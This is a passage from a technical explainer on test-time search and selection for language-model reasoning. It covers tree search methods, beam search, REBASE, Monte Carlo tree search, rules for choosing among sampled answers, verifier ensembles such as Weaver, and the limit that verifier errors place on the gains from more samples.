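where $s \oplus a$ is the partial answer $s$ followed by the step $a$. Finished answers have no next step, so their value is just $r(s)$. Working backwards from the leaves, $v(s)$ is 1 if any continuation of $s$ leads to a correct, validly reasoned answer, and 0 if none does. A lucky guess has no value under this definition, because its reasoning is invalid.

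Taken literally, the definition barely distinguishes between nodes, because a model can always write "that was wrong, let me start again", so almost any partial answer could still lead to a correct one. When the sampling budget is limited, the chance $q$ that one sampled continuation succeeds matters more. With ten continuations, a node with $q=1/2$ produces at least one right answer 99.9% of the time, while one with $q=1/1000$ does so 1% of the time, although both have a value of 1. The automatic labels used to train many process reward models have the same weakness, since one successful continuation is enough for a positive label.

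No algorithm can compute $v$ or $q$ during the search, because that would take an answer key. A process reward model supplies an estimate, and the best algorithm depends on how good the estimate is. Cinquin and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If the scores rank next steps correctly, taking the best-scored step every time is optimal, and there is no need to keep alternatives.
- If the scores mean something only for finished answers, the system should produce finished answers and return the one with the highest score.
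- If the scores of partial answers are informative but noisy, it isn't clear what the search should maximise. Most real reward models probably fall here.

### Tree of Thoughts

Solving problems by searching a tree of partial solutions goes back to Newell, Shaw and Simon in the 1950s. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to language models in the form most later work builds on. They call each step a "thought". Its size depends on the problem, but it should be small enough for the model to produce varied and promising samples, and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps.

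Their best-known test is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each thought is one equation, so the tree is three levels deep. At every level the search works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the numbers that remain and proposes several possible next equations.
2. GPT-4 rates each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over.
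3. The program keeps the five best positions and discards the rest.

Even a crude rating can be useful. If 5, 5 and 14 remain, the model can quickly calculate that they add up to 24, and if 1, 2 and 3 remain, it can rate them as too small to reach it. Yao and colleagues' search solved 74% of 100 hard games, compared with 4% for GPT-4 writing out its reasoning once. About 60% of those single attempts had already failed after the first equation, so checking early kept the search from continuing down paths that could not succeed.

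This method can require many model calls. If each of five positions leads to eight proposals, one level takes five calls to generate the 40 proposals and 120 to rate them, or three per proposal.

For small crosswords, which take five to ten words to solve, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search. The search fills in the most promising word at each step and goes back one word when GPT-4 judges that a remaining clue has become impossible to fill. Without backtracking, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20%. But GPT-4's judgements were sometimes wrong. For example, it classified the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda", and errors like this can make the search abandon a correct grid. Without this pruning, the search found correct solutions to four of 20 puzzles, three of which the version with pruning had missed.

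### Best-first search and beam search

Best-first search keeps a list of all the nodes it hasn't yet extended. It takes the one with the highest score, samples several next steps from it, scores them, adds them to the list and repeats until it reaches a finished answer. Because an early node can always come back to the top of the list, the search can return to any earlier decision, but it may also never finish. In the experiments by Cinquin and colleagues, it reached a finished answer only about half the time.

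A* search is an older refinement that ranks each node by adding a score for the path so far to an estimate for the rest of the path. Wei and colleagues describe systems that get the estimate from a trained model or from similarity to known good solutions. How useful A* is depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Beam search moves one level at a time. With a beam width of four and six expansions, the system samples six next steps from each of four partial answers, scores all 24 results, keeps the best four and repeats. Some versions rank by the latest step's score and others by the total over all steps. The kept partial answers are always at the same depth, so the search cannot get stuck near the root.

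However, beam search never returns to a partial answer it has dropped. Suppose a beam of two holds partial answers A and B, and the system samples three next steps from each. A's continuations score 0.81, 0.80 and 0.78, and B's score 0.79, 0.60 and 0.40. The beam keeps two continuations of A and drops B because of a 0.01 difference in score, which could easily be noise in the reward model. If A contains a mistake, both remaining continuations contain it too. A few levels later, the beam may hold only small variations on one early step.

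### REBASE: spreading a fixed budget by score

Reward balanced search, or REBASE, is Wu and colleagues' answer to this problem. It gives better-scored nodes more children without giving all the children to the top few. At each level the system has a budget of $B$ next steps to share out, and node $j$, with reward score $R_j$, receives

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$

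The balance temperature $T_b$ sets how strongly the shares favour high scores, much as the sampling temperature does for tokens. Suppose four partial answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, with a budget of four children. At $T_b=0.1$, the value Wu and colleagues used, the first answer gets three children, the second gets one, and the other two get none. At $T_b=1$, each answer gets one child, which is the same as continuing four independent samples.

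```
REBASE(question, N, T_b)
    nodes = N sampled first steps
    B = N
    loop
        score every node with the process reward model
        move finished answers to the output list
        B = B - number of answers just finished
        if B = 0: return the output list
        for each unfinished node j:
            sample W_j next steps from node j
        nodes = all the steps just sampled
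```

Beam search with four nodes and six expansions discards 20 of every 24 steps it generates. REBASE scores a node before deciding how many continuations to sample from it, so it generates only about $N$ steps per level, roughly as many as $N$ independent samples would. It also ends with about $N$ finished answers for a vote. Wu and colleagues designed it partly because their Monte Carlo tree search left many solutions unfinished, leaving fewer answers for the vote. REBASE still cannot return to an earlier node, so it permanently drops any node that receives no children.

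### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs, where it helped computers beat the best human players at Go. It grows the tree over many rounds, each with four phases.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree to the most attractive child each time, until it reaches a node with no children.
2. **Expand.** It samples a few next steps from that node and adds them to the tree.
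3. **Roll out or evaluate.** In the classic version, the language model continues from a new node to a finished answer, which the verifier then scores. In the cheaper version a value model scores the partial answer directly.
4. **Back up.** The program adds the score to the running average of every node on the path back to the root.

A formula called UCT (upper confidence bound applied to trees) usually decides which child is most attractive:

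$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(\text{parent of } s)}{n(s)}}$$

$Q(s)$ is the average score of the rounds that passed through $s$, $n(s)$ counts those rounds, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose a parent node has 10 visits and $c=1$. Child A has an average of 0.7 from seven visits, and child B has 0.5 from two. Then A's UCT is $0.7+0.57=1.27$ and B's is $0.5+1.07=1.57$, so the search tries B again despite its lower average. This lets the search recover from a bad early score. If B still averages 0.5 after eight visits, when the parent has 16, its UCT is 1.09 and A's is 1.33, so the search goes back to A.

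```
MCTS(question, rounds, K)
    tree = the question alone
    repeat for the given number of rounds
        s = question
        while s has children: s = child of s with highest UCT
        if s is unfinished:
            add K sampled next steps as children of s
            s = one of these children
        score = verifier's score after continuing s to the end
                (or the value model's score of s itself)
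        for each node u from s back up to the question:
            n(u) = n(u) + 1
            Q(u) = Q(u) + (score - Q(u)) / n(u)
```

The last line computes a running average. For example, a node that averaged 0.6 over four visits moves to 0.68 after a score of 1. Wei and colleagues recommend averaging when scores are noisy, as they usually are in maths. They suggest taking the maximum when the score is a reliable pass or fail, as with program tests, because one passing program is enough.

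Rollouts can take a lot of computation, since each one writes the rest of an answer to produce a single number. Ugadiarov and colleagues replaced them with a value network, a copy of the language model with an extra output that estimates the chance of success. They also found that the usual selection rule focused on a few first steps and neglected the others, and that this got worse with more computation. They switched to sequential halving, which divides the rounds more evenly. With eight possible first steps and 24 rounds, each step gets one round, the best four then get two each, and the best two get four each. Accuracy then kept rising as they added computation, whereas under the usual rule it had fallen at the largest amounts.

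### Limiting the width but keeping the way back

Unrestricted tree search tends to use up its budget near the root, where there are always more branches to try. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on large logic puzzles, the deepest node Monte Carlo tree search had scored was on average only 4.7 steps from the root. Beyond that point, the model completed the answer in one pass without guidance.

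Their own method, published in November 2026, keeps at most $W$ partial answers, or nodes, at each level of the tree. In each round it extends one node by one step, scores the new node and backs up the score as Monte Carlo tree search does. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, it extends only nodes at the deepest full level or deeper. Suppose $W = 2$, level 1 holds two nodes and level 2 holds one. The search can still add another child to a level 1 node. Once level 2 has its second node, the search must continue from level 2 or deeper.

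This pushes the search deeper but still lets it backtrack. For answers up to $D$ steps long and a target of $N$ finished answers, it generates at most $WD+N$ steps, so the total grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. On the large puzzles, scoring reached a depth of 10.4 steps.

A weak partial answer can hold one of the few places at its level and block better ones, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They reduce the problem with an optional rule called prefix deletion. Each time the search finishes an answer, the program deletes every node that shares that answer's opening steps, which reopens those levels for different approaches. This raises the worst-case bound to $(N+1)WD+N$.

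Xu and colleagues report that, on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American high-school maths competition, the search returned to an earlier node at least once in 59 of 60 solved cases. This doesn't show that going back was necessary. In ten cases the search reached a wrong final answer before finding the right one, which is somewhat better evidence that it was, though independent samples also succeed after failures.

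### Counting tokens and checks

The table shows the work for one question, assuming that every answer has exactly ten steps of 100 tokens each. The counts for Monte Carlo tree search assume 64 rounds, with eight new children per round and rollouts that average 500 tokens. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts and depths of 8 to 20 as typical for maths.

| Method | Tokens generated | Scores |
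|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 8,000 | 8 |
| REBASE with 8 answers | 8,000 | 80 |
| Width-limited search, width 8, up to 16 answers, no deletion | at most 9,600 | at most 96 |
| Beam search, 4 kept, 6 expansions each | 24,000 | 240 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with a value model | 51,200 | 512 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with rollouts | 83,200 | 64 |
| Full tree, 6 branches | 7.3 billion | 60 million leaves |

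The figure for beam search assumes that the system starts by sampling 24 first steps. If it samples only six, the total is 22,200 tokens. Hand counts like these come close to measured ones. Cinquin and colleagues found that beam search with these settings generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and that their version of Monte Carlo tree search generated about eleven times as many.

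Tokens from models of different sizes don't cost the same, so Wei and colleagues suggest reporting an approximate total in FLOPs:

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2P_{\text{gen}}T_{\text{gen}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

$P$ is a model's parameter count, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ covers outside checks such as running tests. The middle term, for the reward model, can easily be the largest. If a 7-billion-parameter model generates 24,000 tokens and a 34-billion-parameter reward model processes each of them once, the reward model does almost five times as much arithmetic as the generator. Wu and colleagues used a 34-billion-parameter reward model with all their generators, the smallest of which had only 410 million parameters. They list the same FLOPs for majority voting, which needs no reward model, as for best-of-N, which uses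 one, so their totals evidently exclude the reward model's computation.

### What shared beginnings save

Answers that branch from the same partial answer share its text, so the system generates that text only once. For example, if eight answers share five opening steps that take 500 tokens, and the remaining steps take 4,000 tokens across all eight, the system generates 4,500 tokens instead of 8,000. But if the shared part contains an error, all eight answers contain it.

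To write the next token, a language model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token before it. A server that caches these results can start a new branch without processing the earlier text again. In the beam search from the table, a generator without a cache would reprocess 108,000 tokens of earlier steps. A reward model would process 132,000 tokens to produce its 240 scores without a cache, but only the 24,000 new tokens with one. However, the server has to keep the cached results in memory for every partial answer that the search might go back to.

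Rereading takes less time than these counts suggest, because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. When Xu and colleagues profiled their width-limited search, the generator read 3.67 times as many tokens as it wrote, but reading took less than 1% as long as writing. They expect reading to take a larger share of the time when prompts are long and the generated steps are very short.

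Even with caching, tree search has to wait between steps. Best-of-8 can generate all its answers at once, but beam search has to finish and score each level before it starts the next. Monte Carlo tree search, at least in its basic form, has to finish a round before it can choose the next node. In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, beam search generated about 30% fewer tokens than best-of-N but took more than twice as long, and Monte Carlo tree search took 13 times as long.

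### Search inside one long answer

Current reasoning models do something similar without an outside program. Within a single answer, the model may try an approach, find a contradiction, write "Wait" or "Alternatively", and start again from an earlier point. The reasoning can therefore branch even though the answer is still one sequence of tokens.

*TsuGO* (2026) recovers these branches from the text of a model's reasoning about life-and-death problems in the board game Go, which ask whether a group of stones can survive. A program first finds four kinds of step: proposing a move, reading out the moves that follow, judging the position, and backtracking. A language model then links the steps into a tree and marks each line of play as a win, a loss or undetermined. The text doesn't always make clear which earlier position the reasoning has returned to, so the method merges repeated moves and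 compares several extractions. The recovered tree is an interpretation of the text and may differ from what the model computes internally.

When a model searches within a single answer, its own output determines when to abandon a line of reasoning. The system therefore needs no separate reward model, but it also has no independent check to correct a bad choice. Abandoned attempts stay in the text, so the model can reuse their partial results, whereas each branch of an ordinary search tree contains only its own path. But the text gets longer, and the attempts run one after another.

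Programs outside the model can also reuse work from different branches. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) add operations that merge two partial answers, move a useful step from one to another, join the beginning of one to the end of another, or delete a weak step. The language model carries out these operations when simple cutting and pasting would produce nonsense. They argue that a model that only extends its own text rarely produces solutions to which it assigns low probability, and that hard problems sometimes need such solutions.

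Some commercial systems run several lines of reasoning at once, but their developers have published little about how they do this. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it said the system generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. A month earlier, xAI described Grok 4 Heavy as considering several hypotheses in parallel. Neither company explained in its announcement how its system chooses between conflicting lines of reasoning.

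## The gap between producing a right answer and choosing it

Whether a system draws independent samples or grows a tree, it ends up with a pool of finished answers and no answer key. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure what it loses in choosing from that pool as coverage minus selection accuracy, with both figures taken from the same candidates:

$$\text{gap} = C - A$$

The gap is zero when the system returns a correct answer every time its pool contains one. If a system picks a candidate at random, its selection accuracy equals its single-sample accuracy $p$, so its gap is $C-p$. Drawing more samples raises coverage $C$ but does not change $p$, so under random selection the gap grows by as much as coverage does. A selector is useful to the extent that it makes the gap smaller than $C-p$.

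### A second meaning of the phrase

Many papers instead use "generation-verification gap" to mean that a model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way for fields such as mathematics and games, where solutions are hard to find but easier to check. A large gap of this kind is useful because the system can use the checks to improve its answers, whereas a large gap in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' sense is a shortfall.

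Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the gap in the second sense, as the increase in accuracy when a verifier filters a model's answers. In their illustration, a model answers a question about babysitting pay five times and gets it right three times. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. Under the other definition, the gap for the same five answers is 33.3 points, because coverage is 100% and a system that returns one of the accepted answers at random is right 66.7% of the time.

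The two numbers are parts of one sum:

$$C - p = (A - p) + (C - A)$$

Here $A-p$ is Song and colleagues' gap, 6.7 points, and $C-A$ is Saad-Falcon and colleagues' gap, 33.3 points. They add up to the 40 points between single-sample accuracy and coverage. $C$ and $p$ are fixed for a given pool, so a better verifier widens the first gap and narrows the second by the same amount.

A model can be much better at recognising a right answer than at producing one and still usually fail to choose it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time but judges any single candidate correctly 90% of the time. Among 100 of its candidates, about ten wrong ones and perhaps one right one pass the check, so a system that returns one of these at random is right about 8% of the time. That is eight times the success rate of a single attempt, but 55 points below the coverage, which is the 63% chance that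 at least one of the 100 candidates is right.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) divide even the second meaning into factual gaps (recognising a name is easier than recalling it), computational gaps (checking a solution is easier than finding it) and aesthetic gaps (a reader can admire prose without being able to write it). Evidence about one kind may not apply to another.

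### Rules for choosing among candidates

Let $a_i$ be the final answer of candidate $i$, $r_i$ the verifier's score for it, and $n_a$ the number of candidates whose final answer is $a$. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares four rules for choosing the returned answer $a^*$.

Majority voting takes the most common answer and uses no scores:

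$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, n_a$$

Best-of-N takes the answer of the top-scoring candidate and ignores agreement:

$$a^* = a_{i^*},\qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, r_i$$

Score-weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i$$

Pessimistic verification takes $\bar r_a$, the average score of the candidates behind each answer, and subtracts a penalty that is larger when there are few of them:

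$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left(\bar r_a - \frac{\alpha\ln N}{n_a+1}\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\alpha=0$ the rule compares average scores, and when $\alpha$ is very large it becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues use 0.5.

The table applies the rules to three pools of five candidates, and the correct answer is 15 in each. The first pool is the opening example, in which the 15 scored higher than two of the three 12s.

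| Answers and their scores | Voting | Best-of-N | Weighted voting | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (0.71, 0.64, 0.58), 15 (0.69), 18 (0.30) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 (0.30, 0.25, 0.20), 15 (0.80), 18 (0.10) | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 (0.70, 0.65), 12 (0.75), 18 (0.40), 21 (0.30) | 15 | 12 | 15 | 15 |

In the first pool, the verifier is too weak for any rule to choose the 15. In the second, its scores are accurate enough to outweigh a wrong majority. In the third, a wrong candidate happens to get the highest score, so best-of-N fails, but both mixed rules choose 15 because two candidates agree on it.

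Weighted voting and pessimistic verification can choose different answers in larger pools. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates share a wrong answer with scores of 0.2, and ten share the right one with scores of 0.9. Weighted voting adds the scores and picks the wrong answer, 12 to 9. Pessimistic verification compares average scores minus a penalty, which is small for groups this size, so the right answer wins by 0.69 to 0.16. The penalty is much larger for an answer that appears only once. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a lone candidate's score after the penalty is always below zero once the pool has 55 members. A rare right answer, which heavy sampling is meant to find, will then almost never win.

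Voting measures agreement, which can differ greatly from correctness. Shafayat and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model by rewarding each answer that matched the majority of 32 samples. At first, its accuracy on held-out competition problems rose about as fast as when they trained it with the correct answers. On one of the training sets, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, so its samples agreed nearly perfectly. Ordinary sampling doesn't push a model towards agreement like this, so voting at test time fails less severely, but it is equally unable to tell whether a shared answer is correct.

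### The 2024 plateau

Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, best-of-N and score-weighted voting on their pools of up to 10,000 answers per problem, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage by more than 15 points. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of the three rules was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more of the 128 problems. The gap between coverage and accuracy under that rule widened from 42 to 57 points. Iyengar used the same samples and likewise found that majority voting stays near 43%.

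Brown and colleagues graded 105 GSM8K solutions by hand and found over 90% of them sound. This is evidence that the right answers in these pools were not just lucky guesses with nothing in them for a verifier to recognise, though only for problems easier than those in MATH. Even where the model succeeded less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions followed valid steps, and three of the other four belonged to the problem with the faulty answer key.

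Brown and colleagues graded only solutions with the right final answer, though, and a verifier also depends on the wrong solutions containing mistakes it can detect. Still, a verifier that evaluated the reasoning well should have done better than 41%, and later verifiers have done so.

### A small trained verifier on AIME 2025

Montgomery and colleagues built a discriminative verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They collected solutions to maths problems from ten reasoning models, dropped the problems that all ten got right or all ten got wrong, and trained the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. It reads only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. They then drew up to 128 answers per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, repeatedly picked 32 at random, and applied each selection rule to the same sets of 32.

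| Selection accuracy, 32 samples (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each, and the other three benchmarks are maths. On AIME 2025, voting accounts for most of the improvement, gaining 14.7 points over a single sample. Best-of-N does worse than voting on all three maths benchmarks, even though it uses a trained verifier. Combining the verifier's scores with the vote adds 2.5 points on AIME 2025. The scores evidently contain information that the vote lacks, but they aren't reliable enough to choose the answer alone.

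These margins are small because an AIME year has only 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. Montgomery and colleagues report margins of error of about half a point, but they come from redrawing answers to the same 30 problems and don't account for the luck of which problems the competition set. The better evidence is that both mixed rules beat voting on all four benchmarks, including GPQA, whose biology, physics and chemistry questions are unlike the verifier's training data. Having such a small model read each solution once also adds very little computation.

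### Weaver: weighting many weak verifiers

Downloadable reward models and judges vary widely in quality, and the best one for a task isn't obvious in advance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested 33 of them, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the same candidate answers. Individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Choosing answers by the average score of the ten top-ranked reward models gave a success rate of 69.1% over four benchmarks, barely more than the 68.4% from taking the first sample.

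Weighting the verifiers by quality improves on the plain average by up to 11.2 points if someone has labelled about 50,000 candidates as right or wrong. With labels for only 1% of the candidates, the accuracy of the weighted combinations dropped by about 20% on average. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's quality mostly from how they agree with one another.

Weaver first turns every score into a vote to accept or reject. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are correct, and let verifier $k$ accept a share $t_k$ of correct candidates and a share $f_k$ of wrong ones. If the verifiers make their errors independently, the chance that verifiers $j$ and $k$ both accept a candidate is

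$$P(j\text{ and }k\text{ accept}) = \pi\,t_j t_k + (1-\pi)\,f_j f_k$$

Each verifier's overall acceptance rate is $\pi t_k + (1-\pi)f_k$. Subtracting the product of the two acceptance rates from the joint one leaves

$$c_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)(t_j-f_j)(t_k-f_k)$$

The left side, the agreement beyond what chance would produce, needs no answer key. The quantity $t_k-f_k$ says how well verifier $k$ separates right from wrong, and three verifiers are enough to solve for it. Suppose half the candidates are correct, so $\pi(1-\pi)=0.25$, and the measured values are $c_{12}=0.12$, $c_{13}=0.04$ and $c_{23}=0.03$. Then

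$$(t_1-f_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{0.25\,c_{23}} = \frac{0.0048}{0.0075} = 0.64$$

and verifier 1 separates right from wrong by 0.8. If it accepts half of all candidates, it must accept 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The same steps give 0.6 for verifier 2 and 0.2 for verifier 3. With 33 verifiers there are far more equations than unknowns, and Weaver finds the rates that fit all of them best.

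Weaver uses labelled answers to about 1% of the questions, some five to ten of them, to estimate $\pi$ and set the thresholds that turn scores into votes. The equations also have a second solution in which the good and bad verifiers are swapped, so the method has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. It discards verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, which raised accuracy on GPQA from 52.0% to 72.7%.

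Each candidate's votes then combine by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{votes})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_k \frac{P(\text{vote}_k\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{vote}_k\mid\text{wrong})}$$

If verifiers 2 and 3 also accept half the candidates, acceptance by verifier 1 multiplies a candidate's odds of being correct by 9, acceptance by verifier 2 by 4, and acceptance by verifier 3 by 1.5. A rejection divides the odds by the same number. A candidate that only verifier 1 accepts has odds of $9/(4\times1.5)=1.5$, a 60% chance of being correct. A candidate that only verifiers 2 and 3 accept has a 40% chance, although it wins the majority vote.

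### Weaver's gains and what they leave

With 100 answers per question from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 87.7 |
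| Coverage | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 91.9 |

MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and the two MMLU sets contain multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Weaver cut the average gap between producing a right answer and choosing it from 19.7 points under voting to 4.2. When the pool contained a correct answer, Weaver returned one about 95% of the time.

Much more of the gap remained with a weaker generator. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and verifiers of similar size, voting averaged 57.2% and Weaver 70.0%, against a coverage of 97.4%. The answer format helps explain why that coverage is higher than the large model's. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the small model's single-sample accuracy was 28.3%, barely above chance, yet its coverage was 95.2%. A hundred near-random picks will almost always include the right letter. The 70-billion-parameter model covered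 only 81.0%, probably because it repeats the same wrong option. So on multiple-choice questions, part of the gap consists of guesses that no verifier could turn into a justified answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also had trouble with very hard competition problems from AIMO 2024, where the pools contained few correct answers.

Iyengar used the combined scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released to pick the top-scoring candidate from pools of 4 to 64. On MATH-500 this candidate was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when a language-model judge made the selection. On GPQA it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge. That 43% is almost exactly the first-sample accuracy in the table above, so the released score did no better than a random pick on GPQA.

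That is hard to reconcile with the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report. The settings may explain some of the difference, since accuracy on GPQA in their tests was only 52.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for turning scores into votes. Both papers find gains on MATH-500, but the gains on GPQA look fragile.

The assumption that verifiers err independently is also weak. The average correlation between two verifiers' scores in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data is only about 0.03, but an average can hide groups of verifiers that make the same mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight of the language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that they accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers on average. If the judges erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight, but a third were. Weaver's equations treat such shared errors as evidence that the judges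 are accurate.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Generate-then-select rests on the hope that judging an answer takes less ability than finding one. The best-known support for this idea comes from complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, and P is the class of problems a program can solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. For example, nobody knows a fast way to factor a very large number on an ordinary computer, but checking two proposed factors by multiplying them takes a moment. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

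A proposed pair of factors is easy to check because multiplying them shows whether they are right. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a checker given only "204" usually has to solve the problem to know whether it's right. The written reasoning could serve as a proof, but a program can check it only if it is in a formal language. Otherwise, a model has to read and judge it.

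Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compare a perfect solver with a perfect checker. When a question has one right answer, a perfect solver is also a perfect checker, since it can solve the problem and compare answers. Checking is therefore never much harder than solving. A perfect checker, however, can solve the problem only by trying possible answers one by one, which is infeasible for long answers. AIME problems would take at most 1,000 tries, so for them perfect checking can't be vastly easier than solving.

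Checking an answer by solving the problem again also has no advantage over voting. The model accepts a right candidate as often as it solves the problem correctly, and a common wrong answer as often as it makes that mistake itself, so repeating the check amounts to counting votes. A verifier can beat voting only if it can find errors in a solution without solving the whole problem, for instance by noticing that one line doesn't follow from the line before.

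When a question has many right answers, finding one can be easier than checking one. Chandak and colleagues give the example of naming two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. This is easy to do by drawing two graphs with different numbers of lines. Checking an arbitrary pair means deciding whether one graph is a relabelled copy of the other, and no known method is guaranteed to do this quickly for all large graphs. The same is probably true of programs, because a programmer can choose a simple approach that plainly works, while a checker has to deal with whatever approach the candidate program takes. More right answers don't always make checking harder, though. The task "give an odd number" has infinitely many, and each can be checked by its last digit.

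Chandak and colleagues also measured both abilities in the Qwen family of models, on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems. Picking the right option from a list was much easier than answering without options. Checking was about as accurate as answering, and the smaller models were worse at checking. To pass a question when checking, a model had to accept the right option and reject all the others, seeing each one separately. With ten options and independent errors, a model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time would pass only 60% of the questions. This strict standard is reasonable here, because a system that picks from a pool also has many chances to accept a wrong answer.

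Grading a solution is much easier with an answer key, which a system choosing among its own candidates doesn't have. On hard MATH problems, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, grade another model's solutions. Its agreement with the true grades was 0.98 with the key and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the key.

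How much checking helps also depends on which model generates the answers and which one checks them. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models of different sizes as generators and verifiers on GSM8K. Filtering the smallest model's answers through the largest, which has 72 billion parameters to the smallest's half a billion, raised accuracy by 21.6 points. The large model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points when it filtered its own answers and fell by 3.1 points when the smallest model filtered them. The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, although they did solve some problems. Stronger generators gain less partly because they make fewer mistakes, and the mistakes they do make are probably subtler.

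The evidence that models can recognise an answer before they can produce it is stronger for plain facts. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, to open-weight models from four families. All the models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and they retained the ability to confirm it better when training moved on to other material. After further training on changed versions of the facts, the models gave the new answers but, when asked to check, accepted both the new and the old ones. In that state, a model generates the right answer more reliably than it can pick it out of a pool that contains both.

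## Why a verifier's errors limit what more samples can buy

In the earlier example, a model solved a problem 1% of the time, a judge correctly assessed 90% of its candidates, and the system returned a right answer only about 8% of the time. Drawing thousands of candidates instead of 100 would hardly change that figure, because the judge would still accept the same share of right candidates and the same share of wrong ones. We can calculate from three numbers where success levels off.

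### Choosing at random among the accepted candidates

Take a verifier that only accepts or rejects, and a system that returns a randomly chosen accepted candidate. If the verifier accepts nothing, the attempt counts as a failure. Let $p$ be the single-sample accuracy, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong candidates that it accepts). Each sample is both right and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted at all with probability $s$:

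$$a = tp,\qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

Choosing at random among the accepted candidates is equivalent to shuffling all the candidates, checking them in order and returning the first one accepted. Candidate number $i$ is that first one, and right, if the verifier rejects the $i-1$ before it and then accepts a right answer. This has probability $(1-s)^{i-1}a$. Summing over all $N$ candidates gives the chance of success:

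$$S_N = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-s)^{i-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar proves this formula as a special case of one that also covers mixtures of models. The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are right. More samples raise only the bracketed term, so success rises towards a limit of $a/s$, called the precision ceiling.

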